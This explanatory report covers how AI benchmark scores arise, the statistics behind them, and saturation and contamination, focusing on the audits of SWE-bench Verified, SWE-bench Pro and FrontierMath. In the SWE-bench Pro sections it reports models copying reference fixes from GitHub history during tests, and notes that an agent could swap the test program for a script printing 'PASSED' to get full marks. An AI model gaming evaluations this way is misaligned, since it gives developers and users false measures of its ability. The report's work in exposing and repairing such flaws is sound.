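# Short-lived benchmarks, stable benchmarks and capability indices for comparing frontier AI models

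## What a benchmark score tells us and why it stops separating models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be multiple-choice science questions, mathematics problems with a single numerical answer, or bugs in real software for the model to repair. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, customers consult them when choosing between products, and researchers plot them over the years to estimate how fast the technology is improving. Most of the interest is in frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, and benchmarks stop separating these models soonest. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the test no longer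 tells them apart.

### How a score comes about

GPQA Diamond is a very simple benchmark of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The evaluator sends the model each question with instructions on how to answer, uses a small program to extract the chosen letter from the reply, and checks it against the key. The score is the share of correct answers. Coding benchmarks are more complex. The model works inside a simulated computer, where it reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, and the evaluator then runs tests on the result. On some benchmarks, a second language model grades the output.

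Each of these steps leaves the evaluator a choice. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks itself, describes in *Why benchmarking is hard* how four popular software packages run GPQA Diamond with different prompts and settings. When the institute varied these for one model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, too few to distinguish that spread from chance.

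People use benchmark scores to choose among the models on sale today and to track progress over years. Choosing a model requires a test on which the leading models score differently, run on all of them under the same conditions, but the test can be new. Tracking progress requires a scale that keeps its meaning while models improve enormously. A new, harder test immediately helps someone choosing a model, but it does little for tracking progress because older models score near zero on it or were never run on it.

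### How much of a gap is chance

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions on a benchmark as a sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. A different sample would have produced a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much the score varies from sample to sample. When each task is scored pass or fail, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points.

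The difference between two models' scores combines the uncertainty of both. If evaluators tested the models independently and each scored around 80%, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. By convention, a gap must be roughly twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation. Here that means about 5 points, or 25 tasks, which is more than many of the leads that companies announce.

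The estimate improves when both models take the same 500 tasks, because some tasks are hard for both and that shared variation cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the standard error of the difference falls back to 1.8 points. This calculation needs task-by-task results, which a published table of averages does not contain. The error is larger when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, and Miller found that the true standard error could then be three times the naive one. Models also vary from run to run. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on 15 customer-service tasks rose from 0.733 to 0.867 when one test was repeated exactly.

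As scores approach 100%, fewer tasks remain that can separate models. If one model scores 80% on the 500 tasks and its successor scores 90%, failures fall from 100 to 50, and the gap is more than four standard errors wide. If the scores are instead 96% and 98%, failures also halve, but only from 20 to 10. The gap is then less than two standard errors wide, so the improvement is much less certain.

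### Saturation, contamination, flawed tasks and training to the test

Saturation makes unequal models look equal and makes progress look as if it had stopped. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the top five scores on each of 60 text benchmarks and rated 29 of the benchmarks highly or very highly saturated. That count depends on how their index is built. To keep large tests from dominating, the index treats a 500-task test as if it had only about 22 tasks, which raises the standard error of an 80% score from 1.8 points to about 8.5. It also rates a test as saturated when the leading scores cluster well below the maximum, which they prefer to call stagnation. Changing the assumption about test size moved more than three quarters of the benchmarks to a different one of the five saturation bands but barely changed their order. The order is therefore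 a better guide than the count. Older and smaller tests tend to rank as more saturated, though the effect of age is modest.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, which can raise the score without raising the ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models (models that have not yet been through the final stages of training) a test question and let them continue writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out 96% of the problems in the programming test HumanEval, along with reference solutions that were not in its input. Counting every reproduced question as wrong cut its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first of the four to last. The two least contaminated models lost 1.3 and 1.5 points. The correction is harsh, since ERNIE could presumably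 have solved some of those questions unaided, but contamination this uneven can distort a ranking. Contamination also makes progress over the years look faster than it was, because the longer a test has been public, the more chances its questions have had to enter the training data of new models.

Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so they look for indirect signs, such as a drop in accuracy on questions published after the data were collected. This evidence is fragile. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite programming problems that had shown such a drop, without changing the underlying solutions, and the drop disappeared.

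Training to the test means optimising a model for the kinds of question in a known benchmark, even without copying the questions. The resulting score is accurate for the benchmark but misleading about performance on similar tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports how two finished models did on 89 coding tasks and on versions of those tasks with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%, though some of that drop may be because the altered tasks were harder. Training to the test can also be hard to distinguish from contamination. On a different coding test, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output included grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

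A flawed task has an error in its answer key, tests or wording that can lead evaluators to mark a correct solution as a failure. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, which found many such tasks. If 25 of 500 tasks have a wrong key, a perfect model scores 95%, and the leading models' scores bunch together below a maximum that evaluators don't know. Errors can also favour a weaker model, because one that has memorised the faulty key gains points that a more capable model loses.

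### What new questions and withheld questions can repair

New questions fix saturation only if they are harder. On a new set of equal difficulty, the same models will again score near the maximum. Keeping the questions secret does not fix saturation, because it does not make them harder.

New questions and private test sets both protect against contamination for a time. New questions are clean until they leak. A private test set, whose questions or answers the evaluator withholds from the public, delays the leak but cannot clean a model that has already seen the material. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark with a private test set, notes that evaluators can sometimes detect contamination but cannot undo it. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, publishes 498 questions, hides 500 chosen the same way, and holds 672 in reserve in case the hidden set leaks. Thirteen models ranked almost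 identically on the public and hidden sets, so a new model that does far better on the public set has probably trained on it.

Training to the test is harder to stop. Developers who know the format and subject of a private test can write thousands of similar questions to train on, and this preparation also raises scores on new questions of the same type. Only a change in the type of task exposes it, and only until developers adapt. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, which fits this explanation, but they had only four private benchmarks, too few to settle the matter.

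Writing new questions or keeping questions secret does not fix flawed tasks. New questions have errors of their own, and secrecy makes errors harder to find because fewer people can check the answer key. Someone still has to review the tasks and correct them.

### Why one model has several scores

A model's score on even a sound test can vary widely with the harness and the effort setting. A harness is the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts. An effort setting determines how much computation a model may use to reason before it answers. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the effect of both on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. In the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. A second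 harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. With this harness, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting. ARC Prize publishes both sets of results because the standard harness allows models to be compared on equal terms, while the second measures what a model can do with its maker's own tools.

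Studies disagree about how much the harness affects coding scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding test SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. The scores of six leading models in the standardised harness spanned only 4.9 points. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) changed the harness while holding the model fixed and found differences of 0 to 8 points, all but the largest compatible with no difference. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three models on AI research tasks in three harnesses, and the ranking never changed. Comparisons under matched conditions deserve more weight than figures gathered from leaderboards, so the large gaps may be the exception. A reader who has two published scores but no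 description of the harnesses cannot tell whether the harness made a large difference. There is also no standard correction to apply, because the same change of harness helped some models and hurt others in *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work.

Hardware also affects scores. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic engineers kept the model, harness and tasks constant and changed only the available memory and processing power. Scores on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 points between the tightest and most generous setups. The engineers advise scepticism about any lead under 3 points unless the configurations match.

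### Three responses, and how linking works

Evaluators have responded to these problems in three ways. They can replace a test that no longer separates models with a harder one, as ARC Prize has done twice in its series. They can keep one scale and update the tasks used to measure it, as the evaluation organisation METR does when it rates models by the length of task they can complete. Or they can combine each model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number, called a capability index.

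An index that spans years is difficult to build because no set of tests suits both the oldest and the newest models. The usual solution is linking, which places results from different tests on one scale by using models that took both. For example, if an old model A took one test, a new model C took another, and a model B released between them took both, B's results can be used to compare A with C.

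| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | not run |
| B | 90% | 30% |
| C | not run | 60% |

A and C have no test in common, but B took both. B beat A on the easy test and C beat B on the hard one, so the order from weakest to strongest is A, B, C. We still don't know how far apart they are, since 30 points on one test need not equal 30 points on the other. Suppose the evaluators then run A on the hard test, where it scores 10%. B's lead over A is 30 points on the easy test and 20 on the hard one, so we can treat those two gaps as equal. C's 30-point lead over B on the hard test is one and a half times as large. It would be worth 45 points on the easy test, where B was only 10 points from the maximum, so the linked scale can represent a difference that the easy test could not.

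With this method, an error in one model's score can distort the comparison between other scores. Suppose B had seen the easy test's questions in training and deserved 75% instead of 90%. The gap between A and B on that test is then only 15 points, and C's lead over B, measured in easy-test points, shrinks from 45 to about 22, although C never took that test. Something similar happens if B ran at high effort on one test and low effort on the other, because the tests are then in effect linked through two different models.

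Real collections of scores are much larger and have many gaps. Ho and colleagues linked 179 models across 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their statistical model is close to the item response theory used in educational testing, which estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. To keep the links reliable, they dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Many of the remaining scores came from outside sources that did not use the same harness for every model.

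## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: two coding tests OpenAI stopped recommending in 2026

Replacing a worn-out test helps only if the new test is sound, which recent coding benchmarks show is hard to ensure. In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, then a standard measure of coding ability, and to use SWE-bench Pro instead. In July, it withdrew its recommendation of Pro after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken.

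### How a SWE-bench task works

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Each task starts from an issue, a message that reports a bug or requests a feature. A developer later resolved the issue with a pull request, a change submitted for review, which the project's maintainers then merged into their code. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before that change, looks for the relevant files, and produces a patch, which is a set of edits to the code.

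The evaluator applies the patch and runs tests the model has never seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass and check that the patch has not broken anything else. A model gets credit only if its patch passes all of them.

The tests come from the original pull request, so they are written for one developer's solution and may reject another that works equally well. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user complained that the library ignored the "copy" setting. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out, and the hidden test checks for a warning message in the exact words they agreed on in the pull request discussion. A model that sees only the complaint has almost no chance of producing that message.

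To remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench, OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators and 93 software developers, who screened 1,699 of its tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether its description was too vague and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. One serious objection was enough to remove a task, and 68.3% were removed. OpenAI kept as many as possible of the remaining tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, then added others at random to reach 500. It released this set as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of Verified and 16% of the original SWE-bench. Verified's larger share of quick tasks explains part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

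The screening did not address contamination, and OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, rated the risk of contamination as high. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain also noted that an experienced engineer could complete around 90% of the tasks in under an hour, so even a perfect score would mainly show that a model can make small, well-described repairs.

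### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's researchers wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), they selected the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that the company's older model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

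The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests accept only a particular implementation. One task is to make a diagram tool read the type hints in Python code, but its tests import a function called "get_annotation" that the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In 26 tasks, the tests check for functionality that the description doesn't include. The description of a task from the mathematics library SymPy covers one bug, but the tests come from a pull request that fixed three. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

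The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 audited tasks. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of all 500. Some reports, including The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, applied 59.4% to the whole benchmark. There is no reason to expect the same rate among the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose the 138 that a strong model kept failing, and a task that rejects correct solutions is much more likely to be in that group.

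An audit of failures also cannot reveal tests that are too lenient. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that when researchers wrote stronger tests for Verified and applied them to the 30 top submissions, about 20% of the patches that had passed the original tests failed, and all 30 submissions changed rank. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the automatic grader and would not have merged many of them. A score on Verified can therefore be too low because some tests fail good patches, or too high because others pass bad ones. Nobody has measured precisely how far the two errors offset each other.

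If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record in February 2026. But an Anthropic model has since scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 51 of them. Newer models may be better at guessing unstated requirements, or the reviewers may have been too strict in calling tasks nearly impossible. The model may also have remembered something about the solutions.

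### How OpenAI tested for memorised solutions

OpenAI first noticed the problem in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company's researchers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an "edit_only" parameter that the issue does not explicitly request. In its reasoning, the model mentioned that Django had perhaps added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". It got the missing requirement from its knowledge of the project's later history.

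The researchers then used GPT-5 to automatically question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about what they remembered of each task. They gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, tests and gold patch (the human fix used as the reference solution). For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to question a model and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained that the questions had not supplied. Because GPT-5 knew the answers and could have given them away, a second judge checked the strongest cases for hints, and the researchers read the examples they published.

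All three models reproduced parts of the original fixes or task descriptions word for word on some tasks. Given only an identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected rule for validating usernames in a Django task and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment that the developer had deleted from the astronomy library Astropy. GPT-5.2 received a fragment of a task description and supplied the condition that the fix introduced.

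This is strong evidence that the solutions were in the training data. We can't tell from it how much they raised the scores, because OpenAI published examples and not the share of tasks each model had memorized. A model that reproduces a fix after 15 turns of prompting also might not use it unprompted while working on the code. The "edit_only" task is better evidence of an effect on scores, because the model used outside knowledge to meet a requirement it could not have derived from the issue. Memorization helps most on tasks whose descriptions leave something out, so contamination and flawed tasks make each other worse.

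Other researchers have found signs of memorisation with different methods. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models recalled the paths of files in the benchmark up to 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for files outside it. It also cites a manual review in which about a third of successful patches were for issues whose text or comments already contained the solution. Brand and Denain don't count this as a defect, because people who report real bugs often suggest a fix.

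### SWE-bench Pro and the audit of July 2026

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, had released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025 to address these weaknesses. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, divided into three groups. The public split has 731 tasks from 11 projects. Scale keeps a held-out split of 858 tasks from 12 other projects private so that it can later check whether models have overfitted to the public tasks. The remaining 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 start-ups, and Scale publishes the scores for these but not the code.

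The public and held-out projects carry copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes modified versions to share them on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected companies to be wary of training on such code, though a licence does not technically prevent it. They also excluded small fixes, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files. Human writers expanded each issue with a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names that the tests expect. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, presumably because many working solutions no longer matched the tests.

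OpenAI ran its contamination test on Pro before recommending it in February. It found some contamination, but less often and in milder forms than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. By July, the best score on Pro's public split had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

That rise probably overstates the improvement in the models. The 23.3% figure matches the score Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-5 at medium effort, in runs limited to 50 turns and two dollars per task. Their main results, on the same 731 tasks, already included 41.8% for GPT-5 at high effort and 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Measured from 43.6%, the increase is about 37 points instead of 57. Better harnesses or the shortcuts described below may account for part of that.

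OpenAI published its audit of Pro on 8 July 2026. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents examined each task several times with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. In another review, five experienced engineers assessed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI summarised the two figures as about 30% of the set. It retracted its recommendation of Pro and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

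The reviewers found overly strict tests, unstated requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project, where the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the description fails.

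| | Verified, February 2026 | Pro (public split), July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| How OpenAI chose tasks to review | o3 did not solve them consistently | An automatic filter flagged them |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks found flawed | 82 | 200 to 249 |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 70% to 87% |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4% to 34.1% |

Pro's known rate of flaws is about twice Verified's, although the headline figures of 30% for Pro and 59.4% for Verified suggest the opposite because they have different denominators. Both rates may be underestimates, because OpenAI reviewed only the tasks it had singled out. The comparison is rough, since the filter for Pro also screened for lenient tests and the audit of Verified covered only tasks that o3 tended to fail.

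Models can also pass some of the broken tasks. If the 200 tasks in the lower count were impossible, the maximum score on Pro would be 72.6%, but the best models had reached 80.3%. They may have passed because the tests were lenient, because they guessed the missing requirement, or because they found the solution somewhere.

### Copied solutions and a repaired version of Pro

Some models had found solutions. GitHub projects keep a record of every past change, and Pro's original setup let models see later changes. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, collected runs in which models searched this record for the fix or downloaded the corrected code from the internet. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how CAIS engineers hid the history and blocked GitHub, but warns that more capable models might find other ways to get the solutions.

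Access to leaked solutions can raise scores substantially. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Scale AI and the start-up Reflection AI, reports that one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The paper also cites SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark by other researchers. In that version, blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes, a net loss of more than 20 percentage points on 731 tasks.

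*SWE-Bench Pro V2* is the closest thing to a reply from Scale. It does not dispute OpenAI's estimate, and it reports changes to far more tasks than OpenAI flagged. The team made task-specific repairs to 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, for a total of 480 tasks (66%). Most of these changes were to the grading software or the test environment. For 190 tasks (26% of the set), the main problem was an unstated requirement, an instruction that contradicted the tests, or a test that checked too little. These categories correspond closely to OpenAI's, and the share is near the 27.4% that OpenAI's agents and researcher had found, though the two teams may not have flagged the same tasks.

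The repairs took 23 engineers 404 hours. They rewrote the instructions and left the hidden tests almost unchanged. For each rewritten instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote a patch from the new text, and the team kept the revision only if that patch passed the hidden tests. Dan and colleagues also began grading each patch on a fresh copy of the system. In the original setup, an agent could leave the code untouched, replace the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED", and receive full marks.

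Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%), so the repaired test is more accurate but saturated for the strongest models. Scale added a Hard split of 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Scores on it range from 52.9% to 98.0%. It separates weaker models well, but Dan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not separate the top four systems. The repair also does not address memorisation, because the public fixes are older than the models.

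Other evaluators moved to new tests, which have had problems too. An audit by Datacurve, another data company, found that Pro's tests gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve had an interest in the result because it was launching its own benchmark, DeepSWE. *TestJack* (2026) later examined DeepSWE and classed the descriptions of 29 of its 113 tasks as underspecified. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in June 2026 and has since changed the index again. The version described in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* uses FrontierCode and two other tests, and no longer includes either SWE-bench test.

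### Whether the gap between Verified and Pro measures contamination

When Pro appeared, leading models that scored over 70% on Verified solved only about 23% of Pro's public tasks. Some commentators treat such gaps as a measure of contamination. They reason that models have memorised Verified but not Pro, so the Pro score reflects real ability and the rest of the Verified score comes from memory. Theory Delta, an online guide for developers, attributes a 47-point gap to memorisation unless an independent audit shows otherwise.

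Some of the gap between scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro would exist without any contamination, because Scale built Pro to be harder. By Brand and Denain's count, the quickest 39% of tasks in Verified need an average of five changed lines, and the next 52% need 14. Tasks in Pro need an average of 107 changed lines, so even a programmer who had never seen either test would score lower on Pro.

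Testing conditions also contribute to the gap between Verified and Pro scores. GPT-5 at high effort scored 25.9% on Pro with a limit of 50 turns and $2, and 41.8% in the main results of Deng and colleagues. That changed the gap by 16 points with the same model and training data. Scores also depend on the harness. CAIS found that OpenAI's models did better in Codex, the company's own coding agent, than in a plain command-line harness, by 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 25 points for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 3 points higher in the plain harness than in Anthropic's own report. When a Verified score and a Pro score come from different harnesses, the difference between them includes these effects.

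Flawed tasks distort the gap further. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks whose instructions they had repaired. Every setup they tried before the repair had failed 18 of these tasks, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of the 18. The earlier failures would have widened the gap and looked like evidence that the models could not cope without memorised answers. Copying from GitHub during the test narrows the gap by raising scores on Pro.

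A better test of contamination would compare tasks of the same kind that differ only in whether the models could have seen them. Pro's held-out split nearly allows this, because Scale built its 858 private tasks in the same way as the public ones. As with the public and hidden questions of NitiBench+, a much higher score on the public split would suggest exposure, although Pro's two splits draw on different projects and might differ in difficulty. The 2025 paper gives no scores for the held-out tasks. Until such results are available, OpenAI's interrogation is better evidence that Verified is contaminated than the gap in scores, and neither shows how many points contamination adds to a score.

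### OpenAI's interest in the outcome

OpenAI competes on the tests it audited, and its rivals' scores lose value when it declares a test unreliable. The Decoder raised this in its report on Verified, noting that a contaminated benchmark can make competitors look better, especially open-source models. The audit of Pro appeared in the same week as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Stack noted in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI also stood to gain from Pro's removal, because Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in Artificial Analysis's coding index. The Decoder reported that when Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

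OpenAI's commercial interest may have influenced which tests it audited and when, but it is a poor explanation for flaws that Scale AI's engineers confirmed. OpenAI had created Verified and recommended Pro, so both audits contradicted its earlier judgement, and it named its own GPT-5.2 among the contaminated models. More importantly, organisations with different interests found similar problems. Anthropic, a direct competitor, now screens both tests for tasks that its models may have memorised and leaves those tasks out of its headline scores, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026), a paper from Scale. Artificial Analysis dropped Pro about three weeks before OpenAI's audit because models were copying solutions. Scale had the most to lose from criticism of Pro, yet its researchers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, 190 of them mainly for the kinds of flaw that OpenAI had described.

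In an independent 2025 analysis, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of Verified's tasks were faulty, well below the 16% implied by OpenAI's audit. They took the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved, examined 40 by hand and rejected 14. If the same share of all 85 is faulty, that makes about 6% of the benchmark, or 10% if tasks that only one or two submissions solved are faulty equally often. They judged strictly because they wanted an upper bound, so their sample size probably doesn't fully explain the difference. OpenAI had more reviewers per task and may have been quicker to call a test too narrow.

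Epoch AI has since become more critical of the benchmark without settling that disagreement. Its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" without giving a reason and still cites the estimate of 5% to 10%. Epoch runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not work reliably on its systems. In February 2026 it upgraded its harness and the limits on how much text a model may process, and scores improved so much that its main chart now leaves out all earlier results. Epoch still includes Verified in its capability index.

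## FrontierMath and the question of whether private tests last longer

SWE-bench's tasks come from public code, so the solutions were online before the benchmark existed. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, instead uses problems that mathematicians wrote for it, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, has published only twelve of them. Keeping the rest private did not keep the test hard for long. The best score on its hardest tier rose from about 6% in July 2025 to nearly 98% in September 2026, and over that period Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of the problems.

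### How the test works

FrontierMath has 338 problems from most major branches of modern mathematics. The 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate questions to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students, and the 43 in Tier 4 are research-level. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Ten problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and two from Tier 4 are public. Epoch AI calculates scores on the rest, which are private and include 41 Tier 4 problems.

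Every problem has an answer that a computer can check, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. The model can reason at length and run Python code, then submits a short Python function that returns its answer. It can process up to a million tokens (the small chunks of text that language models read and write), and once it reaches 660,000 it must answer in its next message. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing. Checking only the answer makes grading easy and consistent, but a model can earn the point with an incomplete argument that leads to the right answer.

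### What OpenAI can see

OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has access to part of it that no other AI company has. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of the original version and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself.

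Epoch AI can therefore check whether access helped by comparing an OpenAI model's results on the two groups. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. In Tier 4 the gap was reversed, and the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had seen (7 of 28) and 55% of those it had not (11 of 20). Epoch AI considers neither difference statistically significant, though the one in Tier 4 is close, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. An earlier Tier 4 result points in the same direction. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five were among the 20 OpenAI had never seen.

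These comparisons are good evidence that the models had not simply memorised the answers. They can't rule out training to the test, because practising on problems like the 28 that OpenAI had could also have raised scores on the other 20.

OpenAI's self-reported results need separate care. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI evaluated its o3 model itself on an earlier set of 180 problems, possibly with a stronger harness and more computation.

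### From 6% to 98% on Tier 4

OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score, 6.25%, on the day Epoch AI announced Tier 4, according to the Manifold prediction-market question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% later in 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%. AgentWiki, an online encyclopedia, lists 48% for Google's AI co-mathematician, a system that coordinates several AI agents, but only 19% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model on its own.

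Epoch AI released the corrected version of the test in June 2026. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) gives 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the new Tier 4. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%, or 97.6% before rounding according to the consultancy noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The outlet QbitAI reported that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

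| Model or system | Tier 4 score | Problems solved | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6% | 3 of 48 | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 | Original |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19% | 9 of 48 | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 | Original |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 23 of 48 | Original |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 36 of 41 | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 40 of 41 | Corrected |

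On the corrected version, one problem is worth 2.4 points, so Astra's lead of almost ten points over Fable 5 works out to four problems. Even if Astra solved everything that Fable 5 solved and four more, chance would produce a result that lopsided about one time in eight. The test can no longer reliably separate these two models, and a better model could solve only one more problem than Astra did.

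### The correction of June 2026

Epoch AI had already identified issues with two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, one of which was an error in the grading program. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. The final count was higher after human reviewers checked the problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) were corrected or removed, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4 (38%).

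Experts wrote and vetted the problems but did not prevent these errors. The errors probably went unnoticed for longer because only Epoch AI, the problems' authors and reviewers, and OpenAI could see most of FrontierMath.

A score on the old Tier 4 can't be compared directly with a score on the new one, because both the problems and their number changed. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, solved 18 of the original 48. If Epoch AI had removed seven problems that the model failed and changed nothing else, the model's score would have risen from 38% to 44%. Each of the 12 repaired problems that it could now solve would add another 2.4 points.

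The correction may explain much of the apparent rise from 48% to 88%. Between 29 and 31 of the original 48 private problems were sound. If the faulty ones were unsolvable, Google's system had already solved about three quarters of the sound problems when it scored 48%. That share is an upper limit, because models sometimes pass flawed tasks, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. Still, it suggests that in the spring of 2026 the best systems were much closer to solving all the sound Tier 4 problems than their scores indicated.

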